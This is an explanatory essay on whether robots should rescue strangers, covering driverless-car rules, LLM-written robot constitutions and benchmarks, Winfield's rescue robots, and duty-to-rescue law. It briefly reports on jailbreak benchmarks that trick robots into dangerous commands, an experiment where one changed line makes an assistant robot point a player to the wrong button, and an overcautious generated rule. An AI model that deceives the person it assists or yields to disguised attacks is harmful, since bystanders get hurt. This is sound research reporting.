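Speed involves a similar trade-off. The EU regulation normally limits a vehicle with standing passengers to an acceleration of 2.4 metres per second squared, including when it brakes, so that they don't fall over. At 30 km/h, a shuttle braking at that rate needs 14.5 metres to stop, even if it reacts instantly. If someone steps out 10 metres ahead, the shuttle hits them at about 17 km/h. Braking at 6 metres per second squared would stop it within 6 metres, but might throw the passengers to the floor.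 The regulation allows harder braking in an emergency, so the shuttle may risk bruising its passengers to spare a pedestrian a worse injury. At 20 km/h, gentle braking would stop it in 6.4 metres and nobody would get hurt, but each kilometre would take a minute longer.

Injury figures suggest that a cautious car can protect both groups. In 2025, researchers at Waymo, the American driverless taxi company, compared 56.7 million miles of its cars' driving with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. They also had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where passengers are at risk too. But the comparison is with human drivers, so it can't show whether even more cautious driving would have prevented more injuries to people outside in exchange for longer trips.

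In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries. Waymo said the car had braked from 17 miles an hour to below 6 before the impact, and estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at 14. The US road safety agency opened an investigation into whether the car had been driving slowly and carefully enough before the child appeared, given that it was near a school at drop-off time.

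### From the road to the living room

The social dilemma probably applies to household robots too. Buyers may well approve of robots that treat everyone equally but still buy one that puts their own family first. If so, a manufacturer that makes its robots impartial will lose customers unless its competitors have to do the same. This is a good argument for a common rule like the EU's.

Choices about speed and distance also arise for service robots. A robot with a pan of hot soup can move quickly or slowly down a corridor, and it can hold the pan closer to its owner or to a visitor. Its maker could publish how often each group gets hurt, as Waymo does for pedestrians and cyclists. Judging those results would be harder, though, because there is no equivalent of police crash reports to show how often people spill soup on their guests.

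Homes also lack lanes, traffic lights and rights of way. A car can use the rules of the road to predict much of what a stranger will do, and a court can later work out who broke them. A household robot has no such rules to help it anticipate, for example, a toddler under the kitchen table.

A bigger difference is that passengers are inside the car, so a manoeuvre that saves a pedestrian can kill the passengers. For that reason, the German commission refused to require people to sacrifice themselves. The owner of a household robot is usually somewhere else and stands to lose only the robot, the shopping or some time. Rule 7 would put preventing a stranger's injury ahead of protecting the owner's property. Robots that carry or support someone are the exceptions. If a robot helping a frail man down the stairs let go of him to catch a falling child, he could get hurt instead.

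The rules for cars are also almost entirely no-harm rules. A moving car is itself the danger, so when it brakes for a pedestrian it is only refraining from hitting him. The EU regulation requires a driverless car to detect road accidents and respond appropriately, but only as part of the task of driving. If a driverless taxi comes across a cyclist knocked down by another car, it has to avoid running her over, but its performance requirements don't include stopping to call an ambulance.

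## Written rules for robots run by language models

The engineers of a driverless car have to translate each legal requirement into software, but the developer of a robot controlled by a language model can write its rules in ordinary words. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, recall that in 2009 roboticists thought nobody could program Asimov's laws into a robot, because "they are in English". Sermanet's team at Google DeepMind has since tested those laws, and hundreds of alternatives, by pasting them into a model's prompt, the text that the model reads before it responds. The team calls such a list of rules a robot constitution.

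### How a robot gets its constitution

In the team's setup, the prompt contains the constitution, a picture from the robot's camera, a description of the robot's job and a proposed instruction. The model must decide whether the instruction violates the constitution, give a reason, cite the rule and suggest a fix. In one example, a robot chef has a customer waiting, and the instruction is to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The model finds that this violates a rule about fire and electrical hazards, and suggests turning off the stove first.

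People can write the rules by hand, as Asimov did. Sermanet and colleagues also tried the Hippocratic Oath and the single rule "Do no harm". But they were more interested in having models write rules from ordinary photographs of homes and offices. This takes four steps:

1. Google's model Gemini 1.5 Pro looks at a photograph and proposes a dangerous addition, such as a small child next to the robot or a chainsaw on the dining table.
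2. An image generator adds it to the picture.
3. Gemini invents several jobs for the robot in that scene, and good, neutral and bad instructions for each. A demolition robot may pick up the chainsaw to cut a wooden table leg, but a robot butler shouldn't swing it around.
4. Gemini writes rules that would prevent the bad instructions. The chainsaw picture led to "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".

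For *SciFi-Benchmark*, three of the same researchers used stories instead. They prompted a model to list, from memory, the decisions that robots and AI systems made in 824 novels, films, television series and science books, and to write rules that would have prevented the bad ones. This produced more than 13,000 rules. The model got some plots wrong, but an inaccurate plot can still contain a hard choice.

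A program merges 13,000 rules into a shorter list for a robot to read. It takes one rule at a time and asks a model whether the rule has ethical problems or overlaps with one already on the list. To build a list of 128 rules, the program rejected 1,446 for overlap and 579 for ethical problems.

A model can then amend each rule by looking for a case where the rule goes wrong and rewriting it. Asimov's First Law might stop a robot surgeon from cutting into a patient to save his life, so the model added an exception for minimising harm. The same exception would let the robot at the tram stop bruise the woman's arm while pulling her back. Another rule, drawn from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, allowed robots to use violence in immediate self-defence. After five amendments, a robot could not defend itself if doing so risked harming a human. Boden and colleagues had deleted a similar right to self-defence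 from the British principles.

The researchers released their constitutions only for research, and they want people to review every constitution before using it. One generated rule barred robots from touching door handles without adult supervision.

### How well the rules match people's judgments

Sermanet and colleagues tested the constitutions on their ASIMOV benchmark, a set of questions drawn from altered photographs, American hospital injury reports, and ethical dilemmas. The full collection has nearly three million instructions, mostly for training. The evaluation set has 2,273 instructions in 310 scenes, and people labelled about half of them. A model's score is how often it agrees with people about whether an instruction is undesirable.

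The researchers ran each test twice. In the second run, they told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, but to follow its constitution strictly. This run shows how much the rules guide the model when its own judgment is wrong. The table gives some results for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Constitution | Normal | Good and bad swapped | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
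| Do what a good person would do, amended once | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 128 rules from photographs, merged | 85.6% | 63.4% | 74.5% |
| The same 128 rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

Under normal conditions, the constitutions add little. The best list of 128 rules beats having no constitution by about four percentage points, and a short appeal to what a good person would do works slightly better. Part of the gain may come from the wording of the question, because a model without a constitution had to judge whether an instruction was undesirable, which is vaguer than whether it broke a rule. Long, specific constitutions help much more when the model's judgment is corrupted. But the best one has about 300,000 characters, roughly the length of a short novel, and processing it before acting will slow a robot down. A list of 32 rules drawn from science fiction averaged 82.3%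 and is one twenty-fourth as long.

Amending can also make a constitution worse. Ten rounds lowered the average for Asimov's laws from 75.1% to 67.7%.

*SciFi-Benchmark* has a much smaller evaluation set of 51 questions based on six works, including *The Terminator* and "Runaround". Three people labelled the possible answers, and the main scores cover only the 189 answers on which they all agreed, which were probably the easiest. The fictional machines' own actions matched the labels 21.2% of the time. Gemini scored 79.4% without a constitution and 95.8% with Asimov's laws amended once. However, when good and bad were swapped, Gemini scored 45% with the amended laws and 70.9% with the original laws.

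### One list, many kinds of people

These scores don't show whom a constitution protects. The merging program checks for overlap and ethical problems, but not whether the rules cover the same people. Each rule therefore tends to keep the wording of the scene it came from, and rules in the same list can cover different people.

The 128-rule list from science fiction is a good example. The table shows how six of its rules apply to the tram stop when each is taken literally and on its own.

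| Whom the rule mentions | What it requires | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | Put their safety above all other goals | Puts her safety ahead of the groceries, though the rule leaves open whether it must rescue her or only avoid endangering her |
| Others | Do nothing harmful to them | Carries on, taking care not to bump her |
| "the humans I am designed to support" | Don't put a tactical outcome ahead of their safety | Carries on, because it was built to support its owner |
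| The user | Explain all risks to the user | Sends its owner a message that a woman is about to step in front of a tram |
| "sentient or living beings" | Don't put efficiency ahead of their safety | Accepts a delay for her sake, and would do the same for a dog on the track |
| An individual at risk | Do "not prioritize observation over intervention" | Tries to stop her |

Only the last of these is clearly a rescue rule that covers her. Other rules on the list could hold the robot back. One requires it to consult human authorities instead of acting on its own assessment. Another forbids it to make assumptions about consent, so it would have to ask the woman before grabbing her arm, and the tram would hit her before it had finished asking. That rule also excludes the presumed consent that Sarathy and colleagues suggested for pushing someone out of the path of a car.

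The merging program sorts rules by importance, so the duty to intervene is second on the list, the rule about consent is 18th, and the rule about consulting authorities is 46th. But unlike Asimov's laws, the list includes no instruction that earlier rules override later ones.

The constitutions generated from photographs have similar conflicts. One list of 64 rules tells the robot not to ignore problems unrelated to its task, but also to avoid unnecessary actions that don't serve its current goals.

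Given the whole list, a good model would probably put the woman's life before the groceries and send the robot after her. Her safety would then depend mostly on the model's judgment, and a different model could interpret the same list differently. A designer who wants robots to rescue strangers would do better to write a rule that mentions strangers, ranks above the errand, and permits touching someone without consent when there is no time to ask. Defining "human" would also help, since a narrow definition can exclude people without changing the rule.

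### Do the tests include strangers in danger?

Gemini wrote most of the benchmark's injury scenes from the viewpoint of the person who might get hurt, such as a man slicing carrots without a guard. It wrote others from the viewpoint of someone who could prevent the injury, such as a child's parent. In one scene, a school custodian has just mopped a hallway that students are about to use and must decide whether to put up warning signs. In a scene from the photographs, a recycling robot is told to ignore a curious child and crush the trash.

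The students and the child are bystanders, but the danger to them comes from the custodian's mopping and the robot's crushing. A rule that made robots deal only with dangers they had created would cover both cases but not the woman at the tram stop. Gemini 1.5 Pro got 89.7% of the injury scenes right without a constitution and 94.7% with six generated rules. These published scores combine all viewpoints, so they don't show whether it did worse when the person at risk was someone else.

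A later version, ASIMOV-2.0, comes closer to testing rescue. In one scene from *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025), a three-year-old has one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth. The child isn't the one giving the robot orders, and the robot didn't give him the pill. The model has to identify the likely injury, judge how serious it is, and predict what would happen if it immediately told the grandmother.

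The strongest models of September 2025 identified the likely injury in 92.3% of the text scenes on average. They were worse at judging what an action would do about it, with top scores of 74% for the action's effect and 66% for how serious the remaining danger would be. A robot with those abilities would often notice that a stranger was in trouble without knowing what would help.

Jindal and colleagues also made 287 short videos in which a safe situation turns dangerous, and asked models for the last moment at which a humanoid robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.75 seconds on average, and within half a second of the human answer in 56% of the videos. At a normal walking speed, the woman would cover about a metre in that time, which could take her from the kerb into the tram's path. The models tested are more than a year old, and newer ones may well judge the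 timing better. But the task only tests timing, so even a perfect score would not show whether a model would drop its owner's shopping to help.

The benchmark's 2026 versions mainly test restraint. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a model refuses unsafe commands, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when it is unsure. ASIMOV-Jailbreak, released that November, contains disguised dangerous requests. According to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for an earlier robotics model. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* gives 98.8% and 73.5%. On either set of figures, tricking a robot into hurting someone has become much harder. That protects bystanders from a malicious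 owner, like the one in Asimov's novel who persuaded his robot that Bigman Jones wasn't human. But the results don't show that a robot would help bystanders, because a robot that never moved would also resist every jailbreak.

### Treating people differently

A language model may apply its constitution unequally even if the rules cover everyone equally. *Humanoid Factors* (Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues, 2026) includes fairness and the question of who is marginalised among the ethical issues that designers of humanoids should consider.

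Andrew Hundt and colleagues tested a simulated robot arm for unequal treatment in *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes* (2022). They gave it blocks with photographs of faces on them and told it to put "the criminal" or "the doctor" in a box. The robot used CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. It chose Black men as criminals about 10% more often than white men, and chose women as doctors less often than men. Nobody can tell from a face whether someone is a criminal, so the robot should have left the blocks where they were.

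In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024), Rumaisa Azeem, Hundt and others found similar problems with language models. They asked models to make judgments a robot might need, such as how far to trust a person described by nationality, religion or disability. Some outputs labelled mute people, but not able-bodied people, as untrustworthy.

Both studies used models that are now old, and neither tested whether a robot would save someone. A more relevant experiment would run the tram scene thousands of times, changing only the woman's skin colour, age, clothes or use of a wheelchair, and compare how often and how quickly the robot moved. Speed is worth measuring because a half-second delay for one group could matter as much as a refusal.

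### What makers tell their general-purpose models

In November 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid. A robot that runs on such a model is subject to the model maker's rules as well as any constitution in its prompt.

Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, separates the parties whose instructions Claude should act on (Anthropic, the businesses that use Claude, and users) from everyone else. Claude should still care about other people's wellbeing, but it doesn't have to represent their interests. In a negotiation, for example, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side while working for its own. Claude should also take special responsibility for not causing harm itself, but the constitution puts many limits on intervening to prevent harm that nobody has asked it to address,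 so any duty to rescue is narrow.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, is similar. A model should try to prevent imminent harm by offering safety information that nobody asked for, but it shouldn't take unilateral action, such as contacting someone. A robot that followed this literally at the tram stop would shout a warning but wouldn't grab the woman's coat.

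These limits make sense for a chatbot, which usually gets one side of a story and can't check it. A robot that can see both the woman and the tram has much better evidence, and less time to ask for instructions. Makers who expect their models to control robots should therefore say whether the limits still apply when someone is about to die in front of the robot.

### From words to movement

In Google DeepMind's robots, a reasoning model interprets instructions, plans the task and calls on an action model, which turns images and words into motor commands. A constitution in the reasoning model's prompt can change the plan but doesn't directly control the robot's arms. Sermanet and colleagues tested how models judged written instructions. They also proposed a "safety brain" to check commands before they reached a robot's body, but they didn't build the complete system.

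A small test gives the proposal some support. It used seven driving situations in which an attacker had already tricked the main model into giving a dangerous command, such as driving into a pedestrian. A second model caught five of the seven commands without a constitution or special prompting, and all seven with the best constitution.

But a command can be harmless when the robot receives it and become dangerous later. Carrying groceries home violates no sensible constitution, and if the robot checks that instruction only once, at the shop, it won't consider the rule about intervening when the woman appears ten minutes later. The robot has to keep checking as the scene changes. Gemini Robotics 2.5 does something like this by reviewing its reasoning while it moves. Infobae reports that this raised safe completion of tasks by 43% when people were nearby, though without a starting rate it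 is hard to know how often the robot still fails. The system also runs on remote servers, according to UA.News, which adds a delay.

A model may also fail to understand how a rule applies to the robot's body. Jindal and colleagues gave models written limits, such as a maximum weight or a type of gripper, and asked them to point to objects the robot could safely handle. The best model broke the limits in 38.6% of cases and the worst in 75%. A robot that makes such mistakes could try to catch a falling person who is too heavy for it.

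A rule also fails if the robot misreads what it sees. Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii* describes experiments by Robocurve in which someone told a robot to stab the object that wasn't the bread, and the other object was a baby doll. Across the tests, robots crossed the accepted risk threshold 27% of the time, and 88% of the time when the researchers blurred the camera images.

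Developers combine written rules with other safeguards. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes several layers of protection, from reasoning about safety down to collision avoidance. Limits on contact force are a separate safeguard, and they can protect a person even if the model has mistaken them for an object.

The layers can conflict, however. Parada's robots come to a safe stop if someone gets too close, and The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* adds that they start again only when the space is empty. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that an earlier version of this feature is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Even if the feature worked perfectly, it could prevent a rescue. If the shopping robot followed its constitution, decided to intervene and stepped towards the woman, it would stop as soon as she was within reach.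 To make the rescue possible, the designer would have to let the model override the stop in an emergency, but then a model that wrongly classified a situation as an emergency could override it too.

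## Winfield's rescue experiments

Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol who had signed the British principles for makers, built his robots without a language model or a written constitution. He used to think that nobody could build a robot that chose its actions by ethical rules. He changed his mind in 2014, he recalls in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* (Winfield, 2025), after thinking about what people do when they see someone about to walk into a hole in the pavement. Most would intervene, partly out of kindness and partly because they can predict that the person will fall and that getting in the way would prevent it. Roboticists already had software that makes such predictions, because they test their robots' programs in simulators.

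### Thirty simulations every half second

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, connected a simulator to an e-puck, a small wheeled robot. They call the result a consequence engine. Every half second, it goes through five steps:

1. A tracking system tells the engine where everyone is and which way they are heading.
2. The engine lists about 30 places where the robot could go next.
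3. For each of these, it simulates the next ten seconds, assuming that everyone else keeps going straight ahead at the same speed.
4. It scores how dangerous each outcome would be for the robot and for the others.
5. A rule uses the scores to choose an action.

The simulator runs about 600 times faster than real time, so in half a second it can simulate 300 seconds of movement, or 30 actions of ten seconds each.

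Winfield and colleagues illustrate the scoring with a robot and a person, both near a hole. A score of 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision and 10 means falling in.

| Robot's action | Danger to the robot | Danger to the person | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and to the left | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and to the right | 4 | 4 | They bump into each other, and nobody falls in |
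| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |

The rule, slightly reworded, is:

```
IF   the human is equally safe whatever the robot does
THEN choose an action that is safe for the robot
ELSE choose the action that is least unsafe for the human
```

In the example, the person's safety depends on what the robot does, so the last line applies and the robot moves ahead and to the right. If it protected only itself, it would turn left or stand still. The researchers point out that the rule closely resembles Asimov's First Law, including the inaction clause.

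The rule contains no term for ownership. The engine works with positions, directions and speeds, so it treats an owner and a stranger in the same spot identically. The rule also has no threshold. Taken literally, it means the robot would leave its errand for the slightest difference in the human's safety, the same behavior that exasperated the physicists at Asimov's Hyper Base.

### One in danger, then two

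The team used a second e-puck as a stand-in for the human and a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. The stand-in couldn't detect the hole and drove straight at it. The rescuer was heading for a destination on the far side. When its simulations predicted that the stand-in would fall in, the rescuer left its route and drove into the stand-in's path. This triggered the stand-in's collision avoidance, which turned it away from the hole. The rescue worked in every run. The rescuer was faster, as it could travel up to a metre in ten seconds while the stand-in travelled 70 centimetres.

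The researchers then added a second stand-in, at the same distance from the hole as the first. Over 33 runs, the rescuer saved one of them in 16 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14, making 22 rescues out of a possible 66.

Winfield (2014) explains the 14 failures in a blog post with the same title as the paper. The videos show that the rescuer has time to save one stand-in but "dithers". It sets off towards one, turns towards the other, and reaches neither in time.

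This happens because the engine starts afresh every half second, with no record of its previous choice. When two people are in almost equal danger, a tiny change in their measured positions can reverse the ranking. Suppose a robot stands midway between two people, needs three seconds to reach either, and has four seconds before both fall. If it heads left for half a second and then turns around, it needs another half second to get back to the middle, which uses up its one spare second. If it changes direction again, it reaches neither person in time.

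If Winfield is right about the time available, a robot that committed to its first choice would have saved at least one stand-in in each of those 14 runs, raising the total from 22 to at least 36. But constant recalculation is useful because real robots don't travel in straight lines, and each new calculation corrects the rescuer's prediction of where the stand-in is going. The robot should therefore commit to a person but keep updating its route, with some exceptions to the commitment, such as when the chosen person stops safely at the edge.

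Committing to a choice doesn't settle whom the robot should choose. Winfield's team considered adding a rule for this but decided against it because they thought ethicists, not engineers, should make that decision. Without one, both stand-ins fell in 14 times. A coin toss would have prevented most of these double falls without favouring anyone. A reader commenting on Winfield's post quotes a passage from Asimov's novel *The Robots of Dawn*, in which robots facing an exact tie choose at random and then stick to their choice.

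The dithering is no argument for favouring owners, because a coin toss would stop it whoever the two people were, while a rule that put the owner first would stop it only if one of them were the owner.

### Robots that also take orders

Dieter Vanderelst and Winfield later repeated the idea with NAO robots, which are humanoids about 60 centimetres tall. In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2017), they describe a robot that weighs a person's safety, the person's orders and its own safety. It rates the person's safety as

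*s* = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25))),

where *d* is the predicted final distance in metres between the person and a dangerous spot. If *s* is 0.75 or less, which happens within about 36 centimetres of the danger, the robot ignores everything except the person's safety. Otherwise, it considers its orders and its own safety.

A second NAO stood in for the human in four experiments:

- With no orders and nobody in danger, the robot gave up a dangerous destination for a safe one.
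- When the stand-in ordered it to the dangerous spot, it went.
- When the stand-in walked towards the danger, the robot blocked its way, although this took the robot closer to the danger than the stand-in got.
- When the stand-in ordered it elsewhere and then walked towards the danger, the robot disobeyed, blocked the stand-in's way and then carried out the order.

The last experiment resembles the tram stop, except that the party giving the order was also the one in danger, so the robot never had to disobey one person to save another. A harder test would have an owner order the robot to ignore a stranger and bring the shopping home.

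These robots also had a partial remedy for dithering. A robot's ethical software overruled its current plan only if the best action scored at least 0.2 more than the next best. This stops the robot from turning round because of small measurement errors. In a balanced dilemma, though, neither rescue would beat the other by 0.2, so the robot might carry on with its errand unless it also had a way to break ties.

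A fast robot can make up for some indecision. In *Could we make a moral machine*, Winfield mentions a NAO version of the two-person dilemma in which the "indecisive robot can save them both". In the four experiments above, the rescuer could walk at 8 centimetres a second and the stand-in at only 3, which would leave the rescuer plenty of time to change direction.

### Where an owner would enter the code

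The simplest way to make Winfield's first robot protect only its owner is to replace "the human" with "the owner" both times it appears in the rule. If a stranger then walked towards the hole, the owner would be equally safe whatever the robot did, so the robot would choose an action that was safe for itself and let the stranger fall. It would still avoid bumping into strangers, but only because a collision could damage the robot.

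A later version of the engine makes such changes even easier. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, gave it a list of parties in order of priority. The engine keeps only the actions that are least dangerous for the first party on the list. From these, it keeps those least dangerous for the second party, and so on. If several actions remain, the robot chooses the one that takes it closest to its destination.

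Their list had two entries, one for all humans and then one for the robot. They note that an individual could have a separate entry, and an owner is an obvious candidate. The table applies the method to four possible lists, using the danger scores from the hole example.

| Priority list | A stranger is in danger, and a rescue means a collision | A stranger is in danger, and a shout would be enough | The owner and a stranger are in danger, and there is time to save one |
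|---|---|---|---|
| All people, then the robot | Rescues the stranger | Shouts | Saves whichever person is more convenient for its errand |
| Owner, other people, robot | Rescues the stranger | Shouts | Saves the owner |
| Owner, robot, other people | Carries on | Shouts | Saves the owner |
| Owner, robot | Carries on | Shouts only if this happens to suit its errand | Saves the owner |

The second list is stricter than it seems, because any danger to the owner outranks every danger to anyone else. If the robot had to risk bumping into its owner to reach the stranger, it would let the stranger die. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their method can rule out an action even when it has very good results for those lower on the list. The original e-pucks instead added up weighted scores, an approach that could let a designer give the owner's safety a modest extra weight, as Russell considered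 for Harriet's robot.

Dennis and colleagues also had a computer check every combination of outcomes in a simplified model. The check proved that the engine never selects an action that it predicts will put a human in the hole unless all the other actions would do the same. This kind of proof would reassure a buyer or a regulator that a robot follows its priority list, but not that the list is fair, since a robot that protects only its owner could pass an equivalent check.

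It also doesn't guarantee a rescue. In a simulated five-by-five grid, one human never fell into the hole, but the other fell about 72% of the time. The robot's first move took it to a far corner, near its destination, which left the hole between it and the second human. The engine evaluates one action at a time, so it can't predict that a harmless move will make a later rescue impossible.

### One changed line

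A small edit can also make a robot work against the person it used to help. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) had two NAO robots play a version of the shell game. One robot stood in for a human player, who had to choose between two buttons without knowing which would win. The other was her assistant and knew which button would win.

The assistant predicted how each possible action would turn out for the player and for itself. In the ethical version, it chose the action with the best result for the player, so when she headed for the wrong button, it pointed to the right one. The researchers then changed one line of code so that the assistant chose the best result for itself. It went straight to the winning button and ignored her. In a third version, they put a minus sign in front of the player's result. The assistant waited until she headed for the right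 button and then pointed to the wrong one.

If the assistant's winnings go to its owner, the second version is a loyal robot, and the player is a stranger who gets no help. The third version is worse, because it harms the player without benefiting anyone.

Vanderelst and Winfield considered making a robot check its ethical rules with a secure server and shut down if the check failed. They doubted that this would stop a determined hacker or designer, and concluded that preventing misuse requires laws. Winfield later became more pessimistic. In *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (Winfield, 2018), he seriously doubts that it is wise to put ethical decision-making into driverless cars and other robots that people's safety depends on, because somebody unscrupulous could tamper with it.

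That conclusion may go too far. A driverless car has to predict where pedestrians will walk even if it has no rescue rule, so leaving the rule out doesn't take that ability away from a hacker. A rescue rule does add permission to block, push or grab people, and a hacked robot with that permission could do more damage. A maker could reduce the risk by allowing warnings freely and physical contact only when the danger is severe.

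Ordinary owners could also tamper with their robots. An owner tired of late grocery deliveries would have a motive to move strangers down the robot's priority list, and people on the street couldn't tell until one of them needed help.

### Two drunk motorboaters and a fisherman

Winfield's team left the choice of whom to save to ethicists, but psychologists have asked the public about a similar choice. Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues (2023), in *Innocence over utilitarianism*, ran seven experiments with 3,752 people in total, and a web survey that drew about 19,000 responses. In the basic story, two drunk people in a motorboat crash into a fisherman's boat, and all three end up in the water. A human or robot lifeguard has time to save either the fisherman or the other two. Participants rated the lifeguard's decision on seven-point scales.

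| People | Variation | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| 216 | Basic story | Saving the fisherman scored 1.0 point higher than saving the motorboaters if the lifeguard was a robot, but only 0.3 higher if it was a human, which could be chance |
| 186 and 266 | Robots that looked or thought more or less like people | A humanlike robot that saved the motorboaters got the lowest approval |
| 446 | Only one motorboater | People strongly preferred saving the fisherman, with no clear difference between robots and humans |
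| About 19,000 | Robot lifeguard only | With drunk motorboaters, saving the fisherman scored 6.3 and saving them 2.9. If an engine fault caused the crash, the scores were 4.9 and 5.1 |
| 912 and 811 | Either the fisherman or the motorboaters were drunk | Saving a drunk fisherman over two sober people was 0.7 to 0.8 points less acceptable from a robot than from a human |
| 915 | Everyone was drunk, or everyone was careful | Saving one person instead of two was 0.5 points less acceptable from a robot than from a human |

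People cared more about who had caused the accident than about how many people the lifeguard saved. They also judged robots more harshly than humans, but mainly for choices they disliked whoever made them. When the rescued party was innocent, they judged robots and humans almost the same.

None of the stories involved a robot's owner, so the studies can't show whether people would accept a rule that puts the owner first. They suggest that many people don't want a rescuer to consider only how many people it can save. The German ethics commission took a similar view of driverless cars, saying that people who help create a risk must not sacrifice those who don't.

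Winfield's robot couldn't take fault into account. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* quotes the view that consequences are the only moral consideration such a robot can attend to. Its engine simulates the next ten seconds and keeps no record of earlier events, so it can't represent who was drunk. A robot that did consider fault would have to decide within seconds who had caused an accident, and it could easily get that wrong.

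The web survey gives more support to deciding by coin toss. When nobody was at fault, respondents rated both choices about 5 out of 7, even though one choice saved twice as many people. So they would probably accept either choice between two equally innocent people.

### Blame for standing by

Sundvall and colleagues deliberately excluded inaction from their lifeguard's options. Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2016) included it in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, the follow-up to the rail-car experiments in which people blamed mechanical-looking robots, but not humanoid ones, more for holding back than for acting. In the follow-up, a runaway train threatened four miners, and diverting it would kill one. Participants read that the agent had either acted or held back, then used a slider to rate how much blame it deserved.

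In the first experiment, with 633 people, those who read a neutrally worded story gave the human an average rating of 48 for diverting the train and 28 for leaving it alone. The order was reversed for a mechanical-looking robot, which received 24 for diverting the train and 31 for leaving it alone. When the wording emphasised the single miner who would die, the difference between the human and the mechanical robot disappeared.

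A second experiment, with 941 people, failed to reproduce the result, and participants blamed every kind of agent more for acting. A third, with 423 people, found a weaker version of the original pattern. In the condition with pictures, blame for the mechanical robot was 39 for not acting and 34 for acting, a difference that could be due to chance. The evidence that people blame robots more for inaction is therefore weak. In each experiment, about a quarter to a third of participants also said it made no sense to blame a machine at all.

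A rescue in Winfield's arena would have killed nobody, as at the tram stop, so people would probably blame a robot more for dithering there than for not diverting the train. They might blame its designers most, since the designers could have programmed it to choose at random whom to save.

### What the arena leaves out

Winfield's experiments show that a robot can follow a simple rescue rule in real time, but the setting removed most of the difficulties. The researchers gave the robot the hole's location, an external tracking system supplied everyone else's position, and a nearby laptop ran the simulations. The robot couldn't have responded to a second hole, because its model of the arena was fixed. It also didn't have to tell people from objects or decide whether someone was walking towards danger on purpose.

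The stand-ins were also unusually easy to divert, because they moved in nearly straight lines and turned away when something got in front of them. The woman at the tram stop might walk round the robot, push past it or trip over it. Collisions in the arena did no damage, but a robot heavy enough to stop an adult could injure her. The experiments also included no false alarms, in which the person would have stopped without help. A robot that blocked everyone who walked briskly towards a kerb would prevent some accidents but anger many people who had been about to stop.

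In July 2025, Winfield wrote that there were no ethical robots in the real world and probably wouldn't be any for some years. Language models have since done some of this work in simulated homes, as in the household tests by Kim and colleagues, where the robot has to recognise dangers that nobody has marked on a map. The NAO robots had one safeguard against the overreaching common in those tests, which was to rule out any interception point they couldn't reach before the person did.

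## The legal duty to rescue a stranger, applied to robots

Winfield programmed his robots to rescue others, but a security robot in Huntington Park, a small city near Los Angeles, had only an emergency button. When a fight broke out in the car park of the city's Salt Lake Park in 2019, a woman, Cogo Guebara, pressed the button several times. The robot told her to step out of the way and continued along its route, occasionally reminding people to keep the park clean. Gizmodo's *Useless Police Robot Fails to Call For Help When Needed* reports that someone had to phone 911 instead, and that fifteen minutes later a woman left on a stretcher with a bleeding cut on her head.

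The robot had the word "POLICE" on its body, but Cosme Lozano, the city's police chief, told NBC News that it couldn't summon officers, Futurism reports. Its button was linked to Knightscope, the company that makes the robot, and *Police Robot Proves Useless if It's Not Online* (Ilascu, 2019) reports that the button wasn't working at that stage of the trial. By the following February, people could use the button to reach police dispatchers immediately, according to Knightscope's *What Happened in Huntington Park?* (2020). The police analysis in the same post compares crime reports, arrests and citations before and after the robot arrived, but doesn't give the number of people who pressed the button or how quickly help came.

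The police were paying $8,000 a month for the robot, according to records in MuckRock's *Huntington Park's new “RoboCop” stores pedestrians' faces, scans license plates*, and the City of Huntington Park's *City Council Meeting Minutes* (2020) list its renewal as a "machine-as-a-service" subscription. Knightscope was therefore the owner, the police were the operator, and the injured woman was a bystander. When the police asked the council to approve the robot, they wrote that it could tell a harmless passer-by from a potential criminal, but nobody had made sure that it could pass on a call for help.

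### What the law asks of people

The common law, which English judges developed and most US states inherited, imposes no general duty to rescue a stranger. Illinois Legal Aid Online advises that a witness to a car crash in Illinois can't be liable for doing nothing. But the common law makes exceptions for special relationships, dangers a person has created and rescues a person has begun.

Special relationships include those between doctors and their patients. American courts also generally expect a business to get help for a customer who falls ill on its premises, and many service robots work in such places. If a shopper collapses in front of a supermarket's cleaning robot, the supermarket already has a duty to help him. The woman at the tram stop has no such relationship with the shopping robot's owner.

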